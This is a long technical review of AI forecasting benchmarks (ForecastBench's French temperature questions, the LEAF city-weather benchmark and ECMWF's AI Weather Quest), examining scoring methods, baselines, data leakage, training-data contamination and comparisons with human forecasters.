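Each dataset question has eight target dates, which fall 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years after the due date. The first round, from July 2024, will therefore not finish until July 2034.

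A team that skips a question still gets a score for it. A missing dataset forecast counts as 50%, and a missing market forecast counts as the crowd's probability on the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the second rule may look generous, but without it a team could gain an advantage just by copying the market websites. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, a model must also have answered 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

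Half of the original 1,000 questions were combinations, in which a forecaster gave probabilities for every joint outcome of two questions. One published example, which pairs two French weather stations, shows why combinations are hard. If each station has an 11% chance of a warmer day, multiplying the chances gives about a 1% chance that both are warmer. But warm air usually covers much of France at once, and if the correlation between the stations' temperatures is 0.8, the chance that both are warmer is about 6%.

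With combinations included, the best model in the 2024 round had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.076 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters had not answered the combinations, so Karger and colleagues multiplied the superforecasters' probabilities for the separate events as if the events were independent. This probably understates how well the superforecasters would have done.

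### Changes to the scoring

By autumn 2025, each round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The benchmark had two main leaderboards, a baseline one for models without tools and a tournament one that allows search, extra training and combinations of models. New entrants wait 50 days before they appear on the leaderboards. The temperature questions come from DBnomics, a website that collects public statistics. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, still listed DBnomics as a source in July 2026 and announced updated dataset questions for that autumn.

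The most important change adjusts scores for question difficulty, because models released a year apart answer different questions. For dataset questions, the organizers fit a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster term and a question term. They then subtract the question term, which estimates how hard the question was for all forecasters. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, they subtract the Brier score of the market's own forecast.

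This adjustment matters for the temperature questions because some are very easy. Nearly every forecaster knows that a January day in northern France will be colder than a July day, so such a question gets a low difficulty rating and a correct answer earns little credit. But like the adjustments in other tests, this adjustment does not show whether the entrants as a group beat climatology.

In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the index and mistakenly called it strictly proper. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The flaw hardly matters over thousands of questions,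 because one forecast changes B so little that the square root is almost linear over that change.

### Fifty-two questions from one template

The temperatures come from Météo-France, the national weather service. DBnomics' *Average temperature by day and by station for France* gives daily means for 62 stations, with records generally starting in 2012. Paleka and colleagues note that every ForecastBench question from DBnomics follows one template. Each question asks for the probability that "the daily average temperature at the French weather station at" a named place will be higher on the target date than on the due date. For example, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) used a question about whether the airport at Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on December 15, 2024, than on December 8.

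Only 52 of the 6,402 valid questions in the early bank (0.8%) were about temperatures in France, while 3,220 were about armed conflict and protests. A few of the market questions may also have concerned natural events. FutureBench, another test of how well AI agents predict future events, filters out temperature questions.

Temperature questions can make up a larger share of a ForecastBench round than of the question bank. The original rules call for equal numbers of questions from each of the nine sources, or about 55 each among the 500 single questions. DBnomics had fewer than that, so temperature questions could make up about a tenth of the single questions in a round. If the organizers still draw equally from the five dataset sources, temperature questions now make up about a fifth of the dataset questions.

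Even so, a round contains little independent evidence about weather. All the stations are in one country, and at each horizon all the questions compare the same two days. Karger and colleagues use significance tests that treat questions as independent, and they argue that the variety of topics makes this harmless. That is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole but not for 50 French weather stations, so a reliable temperature score would have to cover many rounds.

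Karger and colleagues report scores for all dataset questions together, so their results do not show whether models or people are better at the temperature questions. But they publish the individual forecasts and outcomes, so anyone could calculate separate scores.

### What climatology is worth

Suppose that a station's mean temperature today is 17°C, and that its average on the target date, three months away, is 12°C, with a standard deviation of 4°C from year to year. To be warmer than today, the target day would have to be more than 1.25 standard deviations above its average. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 11%.

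Anyone can work out this figure from today's temperature and the station's history, with a little arithmetic and no weather forecast. Yet a forecaster who says 11% has an expected Brier score of 0.094, compared with 0.25 for one who says 50%.

The average must be for the same time of year as the target date. Over the whole year, Abbeville in northern France has a mean temperature of 11.4°C and a standard deviation of 5.7°C in the DBnomics record. A model that used these figures would give a 13% chance that the target date would be warmer than a July day of 17.95°C, whether the target date was in August or January. The true chance is much higher in August and almost zero in January.

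The table below gives expected Brier scores over many such questions for forecasters with different information. It assumes the same standard deviation of 4°C, a 6°C drop in the typical temperature from July to October, and no tendency for warm or cool spells to persist.

| Information used | 7 days ahead | 90 days ahead, July to October |
|---|---|---|
| None (always 50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Typical temperatures for both dates | 0.25 | 0.12 |
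| The same, plus the due date's temperature | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus a weather forecast with a typical error of 2.5°C | 0.10 | – |

The 0.17 in the third row is 1/6, rounded, and it would be the same for any station whose two dates have the same climate. If u is the share of days at that time of year that are cooler than the due date, the chance of a warmer target day is 1 − u, so the expected Brier score is u(1 − u). Over many due dates, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of u(1 − u) is 1/6.

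A good seven-day weather forecast cuts the expected score from 0.17 to 0.10, so these questions can distinguish a forecaster with useful information about next week's weather from one who knows only the climate. The last cell is empty because no forecast is much use for a particular day 90 days ahead. Yet a forecaster using only climatology and the starting temperature scores 0.09 at 90 days, slightly better than the skilled forecaster at seven days. Anyone comparing raw scores across horizons could mistakenly conclude that a model predicts temperatures better 90 days ahead than seven days ahead.

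The questions with the longest horizons test even less. Target dates 1, 3, 5 and 10 years away fall at about the same time of year as the due date, so the best achievable score is close to 1/6, though a slight correction for the warming climate might improve it a little.

### An old temperature in the prompt

The questions come with a recent temperature, but not the one from the due date, which the forecaster has to compare with the temperature on the target date. In the July 2024 round, the value supplied for Abbeville was from July 12, the due date was July 21, and the first target date was July 28. A model without tools therefore had to compare two days for which it had no readings, and the second was 16 days after its last reading. That is about the limit of useful daily weather forecasts, so such a model has to rely mostly on climatology even for the "seven-day" question.

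The old value can also mislead a model. Suppose it was 25°C in a place where the temperature at that time of year is typically 18°C, with a standard deviation of 4°C. A model that wrongly treats this as the due date's temperature would give only a 4% chance of a warmer day a week later. But the hot spell may well have ended by the due date, in which case the chance is close to 50%. The model's expected Brier score would then be 0.46, much worse than if it had forecast 50%.

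In the 2024 results, supplying recent values did not visibly change the best model's score on dataset questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same instructions, scored 0.138 both with and without them. That score covers all the dataset sources, so the values may have helped with some and hurt with others.

A model with tools can do much better, because it can look up the latest readings and a weather service's forecasts for both dates. The seven-day question tests whether the model finds the right forecast, reads the value for the right station and day, and allows for the forecast's usual error. These abilities are useful, but the meteorological skill comes from the weather service.

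### How much climate models remember

Language models without tools can estimate typical temperatures well enough to do fairly well on the longer horizons. In the most detailed test of this, *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues asked 17 model configurations for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land. They repeated each question ten times per configuration and compared the average answer with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model.

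Most models had a root-mean-square error (which gives large misses extra weight) of 3 to 6°C. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an error of 3.5°C overall, 1.9°C below 500 meters, where about 60% of the points are, and more than 11°C above 2,500 meters. The highest overall error, 10.2°C, came from a model specially trained on texts about climate.

Errors rose by an average of 27% when the researchers gave only coordinates, without the country, region and nearest city. ForecastBench names the station, so its questions make recall easier.

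In the three-month example, an error of 2°C in the station's October average worsens the expected Brier score only slightly. A model that used an average of 14°C, instead of the correct 12°C, would give a 23% chance of a warmer day. With an average of 10°C, it would give 4%. The expected scores would be 0.109 and 0.099, compared with 0.094 for the correct 11%, so both forecasts would keep most of the advantage over a forecast of 50%. This assumes that the model has correct figures for the starting temperature and how much temperatures vary, and can turn these into a probability. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested none of this, and they asked only about July. The models they tested are also at least a year old, and newer ones may have memorized more.

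In the same study, GPT-5's estimate of the average warming on land between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024 was 0.96°C, close to the 1.05°C in ERA5. But its answers about which places had warmed more or less were almost uncorrelated with the real pattern. This is a minor problem for forecasts at a single French station, even ten years ahead, because a few tenths of a degree of warming are small compared with the ordinary variation from year to year. It would matter much more in a test of which places will warm fastest.

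The 90-day temperature questions therefore test whether a model can recall the climate, look up a starting temperature, and give calibrated probabilities. The questions have some use because a model can fail at any of these, but a good score would not be evidence that a model can predict weather.

### AI and skilled human forecasters in 2026

In the 2024 round, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public. The superforecasters had an overall Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122. On dataset questions alone, the superforecasters scored 0.118, the public 0.153 and the best model 0.138. In autumn 2025 the superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Bastani and colleagues projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

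AI systems caught up sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It searches for current information, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning.

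"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". The institute tested whether each system's score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, while those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead.

The human forecasts are also old. The superforecasters gave them once, in July 2024, and current models have answered different questions, so the difficulty adjustment has to link the two through models that took part in between. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this compares steadily improving systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute that runs ForecastBench lists the same weakness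 and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has compared people and AI systems more directly than ForecastBench, by having both answer the same questions. Its review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. On a scale where zero means a tie, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, and only the second result was compatible with a tie at the 95% level. The professionals also led the individual bots on the site's current leaderboard. The team comparisons end a year before the July announcement, so they do not contradict ForecastBench's finding.

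### Why parity says little about weather

Even if AI systems have fully caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, they may not be good at predicting natural events. Temperature questions account for perhaps a tenth of the overall score, so a system could make up for poor results on them with better ones on share prices or conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that models may have an advantage on dataset questions because these involve looking up data and establishing base rates.

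*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared its own system, one of the best, with a program that used no language model and only repeated the base rate for each type of question. In a backtest on dataset questions, the system scored 62.7 on the Brier Index and the program scored 58.3. These convert to Brier scores of 0.139 and 0.174, a skill of 0.20. An earlier Cassi system scored 59.6, which was not significantly better than the base rates. For the temperature questions, the paper's system relied on a statistical method based on similar past cases, because the language model handled seasonal data poorly.

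The human scores are an equally poor guide to skill at forecasting weather. Every temperature question in the 2024 human round compared a later day with the same Sunday in July. Two of the four target dates in the published comparison, October 19 and January 17, were bound to be colder in most of France unless that Sunday had been unusually cool. Superforecasters also earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, so a model that matched them on temperatures would not have shown that it could forecast weather as well as a meteorologist.

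The market questions have a better reference, which is the market's price. Forecasters see this price in the question, so Dominus could check whether they improved on it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. For the seven-day temperature questions, the organizers could use Météo-France's forecast for each station in the same way, by saving it on the due date and turning it into a probability.

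## LEAF: language models forecasting city weather with and without reports

In ForecastBench, each model must find current weather information itself or do without it. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) instead gives language models recent temperatures, once alone and once with dated weather reports, to measure how much the reports help. The benchmark also covers share prices, commodities, electricity demand and Polymarket questions.

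### The weather task

The weather questions concern ten US cities, including Miami, Denver and Seattle, between October 2025 and early February 2026. For each forecast, a model receives the hourly temperatures of the previous 14 days and answers three kinds of questions about the next three or seven days:

- **Hourly values.** The model gives a temperature for every hour, so 72 or 168 numbers.
- **Daily extremes.** It gives each day's high and low.
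- **Trend.** It says whether the lowest temperature of the coming days will be more than 1.5°C above the previous day's low ("up"), more than 1.5°C below it ("down"), or in between ("neutral").

The models give single values and labels, not probabilities, so the weather task does not measure calibration.

Tan and colleagues express temperature errors in standard deviations, not degrees. In their San Francisco example, two weeks of hourly readings have a standard deviation of roughly 2.5°C, so an error of 0.64 would be about 1.6°C. In a city with a standard deviation of 6°C, the same score would mean an error of almost 4°C. For the daily extremes, the unit is the standard deviation of the highs or the lows alone, which leaves out the swing between day and night, so errors on the daily and hourly forecasts are not comparable.

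### How agents gather and check the reports

A retrieval agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google search, looks for everything published on a given day that is relevant to a city's temperature. It searches in several rounds and is given its earlier results each time so that it doesn't repeat them. It collected 5,271 reports for the weather task.

Two other agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then check each report. Each agent searches for evidence that the report is true and works out when its latest detail became public. A report is kept only if both agents accept it and agree on the date. This step removed 24% of the weather reports.

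An example from the political questions shows why the date matters. A report dated June 13, 2025, mentioned that Japan's prime minister had resigned in September 2025. With this report in the prompt, a model gave a 92% chance to an outcome it otherwise rated at 0%.

Tan and colleagues tested the checks by paying 47 specialists, including ten meteorologists, to examine 500 reports, 100 from each domain. Without the checking agents, 43 reports (8.6%) contained information from after their stated date. With the agents, the number fell to eight (1.6%), and five of those were off by one day.

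Only one of the eight leaks was in a weather report. The report, dated December 4, included a sentence about freezing drizzle in Washington from the next day's advisory. Tan and colleagues argue that a one-day slip hardly matters when the forecast covers three or seven days. This argument is less convincing for weather, because one day is a third of the shorter period and the first day is the easiest to predict.

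A low leak rate per report can still affect many forecasts. The San Francisco prompt includes a report numbered 57. If 1% of reports leak independently, a prompt with 57 reports has a 44% chance of containing at least one leak. Most leaks would be harmless, since a two-week-old report that contains information from the day after its date reveals nothing about next week. The harmful leaks would be in reports from the last day or two before the forecast.

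Fabrication was a bigger problem than leakage in the weather reports. The specialists found eight invented or contradicted reports among the 500, and seven were about weather. One described a fire-weather warning for Denver that nobody had issued, and another reversed an official temperature outlook for Seattle. Most such inventions would make forecasts worse. But one described an official map from January 11 as showing a risk of heavy snow in New York. The map showed no such risk, although the snow did come later, according to the reviewer. The audit counts this report as a fabrication, not a leak. The match may be a coincidence, or the retrieval agent may have turned knowledge of the later storm into a forecast that nobody had made.

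### Why searches of the past leak

Such leaks happen because a search engine shows the web as it is today. Paleka and colleagues found that date limits often fail because publishers update pages without changing the date, or because comments and sidebars contain newer material. The ranking of old pages can also reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, a search run today for New York weather in early January could favor pages about a storm that came later.

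*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses two defenses against later information in search results. Half of the results come from an archive of pages captured before the forecast date, ranked without any later information. The other half come from the live web, where a language model reads each page and withholds it if it contains later information or if its timing is unclear. The model is not shown the question or the answer, so it cannot favor evidence for the correct answer. In runs that used only the live web, it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. A more thorough review of 3,087 pages found 14 that the standard review had wrongly let through.

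A prospective test needs no such defenses, but LEAF's weather results come from a backtest. Although Tan and colleagues call the benchmark "living" because they keep adding recent data, one of their models, Claude Opus 5, came out in July 2026 and forecast the previous winter's temperatures. Live search has its own weakness, though. Xu and colleagues note that FutureX, a test on events that are still open, has documented fabricated and out-of-date web pages among the evidence that models find.

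### The results

The table gives three-day results for five of the language models, without and then with reports, and for four methods that use only past temperatures. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0 are time-series models, which learn from large collections of numerical data and cannot read text.

| Forecaster | Trend, % correct | Hourly error | Error on daily highs and lows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45.9 → 69.3 | 0.808 → 0.639 | 1.016 → 0.707 |
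| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51.7 → 69.8 | 0.917 → 0.865 | 0.989 → 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2 → 68.3 | 0.810 → 0.780 | 1.036 → 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 → 61.3 | 0.847 → 0.735 | 1.006 → 0.764 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.8 → 62.6 | 1.077 → 1.000 | 1.020 → 0.827 |
| Chronos-2 | – | 0.693 | 1.032 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | – | 0.699 | 1.035 |
| Repeating the latest readings | – | 0.848 | 1.067 |
| Average of the past 14 days | – | 0.877 | 1.183 |

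The reports helped every language model in the table on every task. Without them, no language model matched Chronos-2 on hourly temperatures, and several did worse than repeating the latest readings. With them, Claude Opus 5's error was 8% smaller than Chronos-2's at three days and 10% smaller at seven (0.774 against 0.859). It was the only language model to beat Chronos-2 at three days. At seven days, Claude Sonnet 5 also clearly beat Chronos-2, and two older Claude models roughly tied with it.

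The gains on the trend question are unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 gained 23 percentage points, and the published margins of error are about 4 points either way. Those margins assume that all 540 three-day forecasts are independent, but forecasts for neighboring cities are not. Even if the 540 forecasts carried only as much information as 108 independent ones, the margin would be about 9 points.

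### A trend question that favors "down"

The trend scores are harder to interpret, because the question compares the lowest temperature over several days with the low of a single day. The more future days there are, the more likely one of them is to be colder. If the lows of eight days came in random order, the coldest would fall among the seven future days seven times out of eight.

The 1.5°C threshold makes "down" somewhat less common than that. If each day's low varied independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 4°C, a forecaster who always answered "down" would be right about 65% of the time at three days and 80% at seven. Actual cold and warm spells persist, which lowers both figures. Even so, guessing randomly among the three answers, which would be right a third of the time, is far too weak a baseline for judging a score of 69%. The published trend results for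 weather include only language models, not a forecaster who always gives the same answer.

Two patterns in the results suggest that this matters. First, the best models did better on trend questions at seven days than at three. With reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 68% to 78%, although its temperature errors also grew, as expected. Second, models with similarly accurate temperature forecasts had very different trend scores. Given only past temperatures, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the next seven days' highs and lows slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (1.136 against 1.163), but it got only 26% of the seven-day trend questions right, while Gemini got 71%. This gap probably has more to do with how the models interpreted the question than with how well they can forecast the weather.

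The jump from 45.9% to 69.3% is therefore weak evidence of forecasting ability. Some of it may come from reports making a model more likely to answer "down" regardless of the weather. The errors in predicted temperatures are a better measure of forecasting ability.

### Official forecasts among the reports

The reports include official weather forecasts. In the San Francisco example, the model had to predict the three days after December 18, 2025. On most nights in the previous two weeks, the low had been around 5 to 7°C. But the prompt contained that day's forecast from the US National Weather Service, which put the coming nights in the low to mid 50s Fahrenheit (about 11 to 13°C) and the days in the high 50s to low 60s. Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanation of its forecast gives the same ranges in nearly the same words.

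In this case, several reports in the prompt stated that an incoming band of moist Pacific air would narrow the gap between day and night temperatures. Tan and colleagues credit the model with deducing this, but it only converted the forecast to Celsius and spread it over 72 hours. Other examples contain the official outlooks for 6 to 10 and 8 to 14 days ahead.

The pattern of gains also fits this explanation. Public forecasts usually state a high and a low for each day, and the reports helped most consistently with predicting these extremes. All 12 language models tested on three-day extremes had errors close to that of Chronos-2 without reports (0.99 to 1.06) and much lower errors with them (0.68 to 0.87). Reports reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's error on the extremes by 32% but its hourly error by only 6%.

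Chronos-2, the time-series model, received only two weeks of temperatures, while the language model also received the conclusions of professional forecasters, who use satellites, weather balloons and numerical models of the atmosphere. Tan and colleagues did not include a numerical weather model or the official forecast itself among their baselines. Their results show that text can contain useful information that past temperatures lack, but not that a language model can predict next week's weather without those conclusions.

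### Is copying a forecast a skill?

Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark on the view that using sources well is an ability worth testing. Their reviewer allows any forecast published before the question date, because a person forecasting on that date would have considered it. But they block prediction-market pages because they compare the models' forecasts with the market price.

LEAF's results partly support this reply. Every model received the same reports, but their hourly errors at three days ranged from 0.639 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.097 for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which did worse than if it had repeated the latest readings. Some models evidently have difficulty finding the relevant forecast among dozens of reports, some of them invented, and turning it into hourly values. Wang and colleagues likewise found that agents sometimes trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements.

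The objection still holds if someone takes the score as evidence of skill at forecasting weather. The remedy Paleka and colleagues propose for prediction markets is to score only the improvement on the published forecast. Applying it here could change the verdict on LEAF's best model. If the official forecast had an hourly error of 0.50 in LEAF's units, Claude Opus 5's error of 0.639 would be 28% higher, even though the reports had reduced it by 21%.

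To find where the improvement comes from, the testers could also remove official forecasts from the reports and leave everything else, such as accounts of current conditions. If the gain disappeared, that would mean the model had relied on the forecasts. If some of it remained, the model had either drawn its own conclusions from the remaining text or found traces of the forecasts in it.

### Was the weather already in the training data?

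All the weather in the test predates the training cutoff of Claude Opus 5, the best model on hourly temperatures, although Tan and colleagues write that they test models only on periods after their cutoffs. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Opus 5* gives a cutoff of May 2026, about three months after the last weather in the test. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, so most of the test period falls before that model's cutoff too.

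The same page gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would put the whole test period after it. But Llamaha, a website that compares AI models, lists two dates for Sonnet 4.6, August 2025 for reliable knowledge and January 2026 for the training data. It lists a cutoff of January 2025 for the Gemini 3 family, including Gemini 3.1, well before the test period.

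The results show little sign that the later cutoffs helped. Without reports, Claude Opus 5 had almost the same hourly error as Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.808 and 0.810). Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, with or without reports. Models probably retain few hourly temperatures from particular days, but a report about a named storm could still prompt a model to recall what followed, which would look like skill at using reports. The gain from reports does not depend on such memories, since reports cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on daily extremes by 26%. But at three days, only Claude Opus 5's results support the claim that a language model can beat a time-series model on hourly temperatures. Repeating the test with weather from after that model's release would rule out memory as the explanation.

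LEAF's 147% figure for how much contamination inflates scores on old data comes from share-price questions and has no direct bearing on weather. Tan and colleagues compared two models' accuracy on price trends from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' cutoffs, with their accuracy on trends from October 2025 to April 2026. When asked whether shares in mid-sized companies would rise, fall or stay level over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 87% of the time in the older period and 41% in the newer one.

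The 147% is the average of 16 relative gains like this one, and two extreme cases raise it well above the median of about 99%. In one, a harder version of the question with five possible answers, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy was 8% in the newer period and 68% in the older one, a gain of 770%. The other case shows a gain of 406%. Some of the difference may also be because markets were easier to predict in 2023 and 2024, though this could hardly explain accuracy of around 90% on three- and six-month trends.

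### Language models that work with weather models

A 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues found no language-model agent that matches specialized weather models at numerical prediction. Rather than judging agents by that comparison, they recommend holding the numerical forecast fixed and testing whether the language model helps people interpret warnings or respond faster. They add that these improvements "should not be reported as improved meteorological skill".

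Several recent projects divide the work this way. In *Zephyrus*, Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes code to look up weather data and run Stormer, a specialized weather model that supplies the forecasts. On 2,230 questions, the agent was right up to 44 percentage points more often than text-only language models, though the hardest tasks remained difficult.

Other tests leave only the writing to the language model. *AFDBench* (2026) supplies numbers from Google's WeatherNext 2, another specialized model, and asks for a discussion like those National Weather Service forecasters publish. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) instead supplies a reconstruction of the weather that followed, so that errors in a numerical forecast cannot affect the score. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can describe a weather pattern, but it does not test forecasting.

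## The AI Weather Quest: forecasts three and four weeks ahead

The AI Weather Quest is a prospective test of specialized weather models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization with one of the world's leading physics-based weather models, has run the contest since August 2025. Each week, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the globe three and four weeks ahead. At this range even the best systems do only slightly better than climatology.

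### A weekly round

Teams prepare forecasts every Thursday for two periods, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, according to ECMWF's *Welcome to the AI Weather Quest confluence hub*. They submit probabilities for five categories of each variable, from lowest to highest, at about 29,000 points on a global grid spaced 1.5 degrees apart. The category boundaries come from 20 years of past weather at each point for the same time of year, so each category has a historical frequency of 20%. A team may enter up to three models and use any method that involves AI or statistics, including correcting a physics-based forecast.

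The competition publishes its scores on day 37, according to *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2025). The outcomes come from a preliminary version of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather, and Talib and colleagues warn that this may favor systems built like ECMWF's own. The competition scores temperature and rainfall only over land, and it excludes rainfall in places that are almost always dry.

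The contest year has four 13-week periods. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, a team qualifies for a period's final ranking only if it submits forecasts every week with the same model. Anyone can download the forecasts afterwards and check the scores.

### Why skill is scarce after two weeks

Measurements of today's atmosphere lose most of their value for forecasting three or four weeks ahead, and slow changes in the oceans do not yet help much at that range. Meteorologists call it the "predictability desert".

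Forecast skill three and four weeks ahead depends on a few large patterns, which *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes. One is the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy tropical rain that moves slowly eastward around the globe and influences weather far away. Another is a sudden warming of the stratosphere over the Arctic, which can bring cold weather to northern Europe for weeks. When such a pattern is active, the weather in some regions becomes more predictable. At other times there may be almost no predictable signal.

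This makes the patterns hard to learn from and skill hard to measure. The five years that Schloer and colleagues set aside for testing contained only four major stratospheric warmings. A model that forecasts one day at a time also has to repeat that step for weeks, so small errors can grow into large ones.

### What a small skill score means

ECMWF adds up each model's ranked probability score over all grid points and weeks, weighted by area, and converts the total into a skill score relative to climatology. The climatology forecast gives every category a 20% probability and has a skill of 0.

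The best skill scores are below 0.1 for most variables, but forecasts that score this low could still be useful. Suppose a forecaster can tell each week which way the odds lean, and correctly gives the five categories probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The expected penalty is 0.735, against 0.80 for climatology, so the skill is only 0.08. Knowing that a very warm week has a 30% chance instead of 20% could help a power company.

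Confident errors lower a score far more than modest skill raises it. A forecaster who always put 100% on the highest category would score about −1.5. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) lists results for Fahamu, a team from a climate center in Kenya that ran an openly available ECMWF model designed for shorter forecasts. The team's pressure forecasts beat climatology in eight of the ten weeks listed, but its rainfall forecasts scored between −1.0 and −1.5 every week.

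Even a model with no systematic errors can score below zero if it makes too few runs. Forecasters usually turn an ensemble into probabilities by counting how many runs fall in each category, and with few runs the counts are noisy. If the runs are random draws from the historical record, the expected skill is −1/M, where M is the number of runs. Ten runs would score −0.10 on average, and 200 runs −0.005. This helps explain why, in the year before the contest, only two of six physics-based models from national and international centers consistently beat climatology. When Talib and colleagues adjusted for the number of runs, the Japanese and Korean models also consistently beat it for temperature and pressure.

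A forecaster can show some skill at temperature just by knowing that the climate is warming, because this year's weeks tend to be warmer than those of the past 20 years. In a place where the average has risen by half of the usual week-to-week variation (one standard deviation), a forecaster who knew only this would score about 0.13. Where it has risen by a tenth of a standard deviation, the score would be less than 0.01. The first case is more likely in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, and the second at higher latitudes.

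### The first year's results

In the first period, from September to November 2025, 35 teams took part and 13 qualified for the overall ranking, which averages the three variables. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 13 beat climatology at both lead times. From December to February, seven of 18 qualifying teams did so.

MicroEnsemble, a team led by Microsoft researchers, won both periods with a model called MicroDuet. In the autumn it came first for every variable at both lead times. The runner-up was CMAandFDU, from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University. In winter, LP, a team from a regional climate center in China, came second at three weeks and third at four weeks, while ECMWF's team came third and fourth.

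LP's winter scores show how small the differences are. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) compares LP's model, LPM, with ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The averages in the last row are calculated from the other figures.

| Variable | IFS, days 19–25 | LPM, days 19–25 | IFS, days 26–32 | LPM, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
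| Pressure | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Rainfall | 0.013 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.046 |
| Average | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

Most of LPM's lead over the IFS came from its rainfall forecasts, and it did worse on pressure. Talib and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the weekly scores of the best model of each type with those of the IFS. The best model that used no physics-based forecast and the best hybrid of the two approaches were significantly better than the IFS only for rainfall, though MicroDuet was significantly better for every variable and lead time.

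Earlier, in December 2025, ECMWF reported that the average AI model outperformed the average physics-based model for all variables and lead times, with the largest gains in the tropics. But several of the physics-based models were weak, so their average is much easier to beat than the IFS.

Different teams led the later periods. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers who presented their work after the spring period. MicroEnsemble is not among them, but its forecasts may not have got worse, since a single missed week would have kept it out of the ranking. The September 2026 webinar on the whole year featured CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT.

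More models beat climatology as the year went on, and ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes most of the growth to new entrants. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive skill changed little. The counts for the first two periods are consistent with this, as five of 13 teams (38%) beat climatology in the first and seven of 18 (39%) did in the second. ECMWF had initially credited improvements to the models, because three steady entrants' scores had stayed level during the autumn, which suggested that the weather had not become easier to predict.

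It is hard to tell how much any one team improved, because the weather differs between seasons and teams may change their models between periods, though not within one. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #7 Summary of results* (2026) notes that these model updates are difficult to link to changes in performance.

### Correcting and combining physics-based forecasts

MicroDuet corrects the IFS forecast with two methods and combines the resulting probabilities. The first is probabilistic bias correction, which Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. It learns how the IFS's past probabilities were wrong at each place and time of year, separately learns how to blend the forecast with recent observations and climatology, and averages the two results. The second, PoET, is a neural network that adjusts all the runs in the ensemble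 together.

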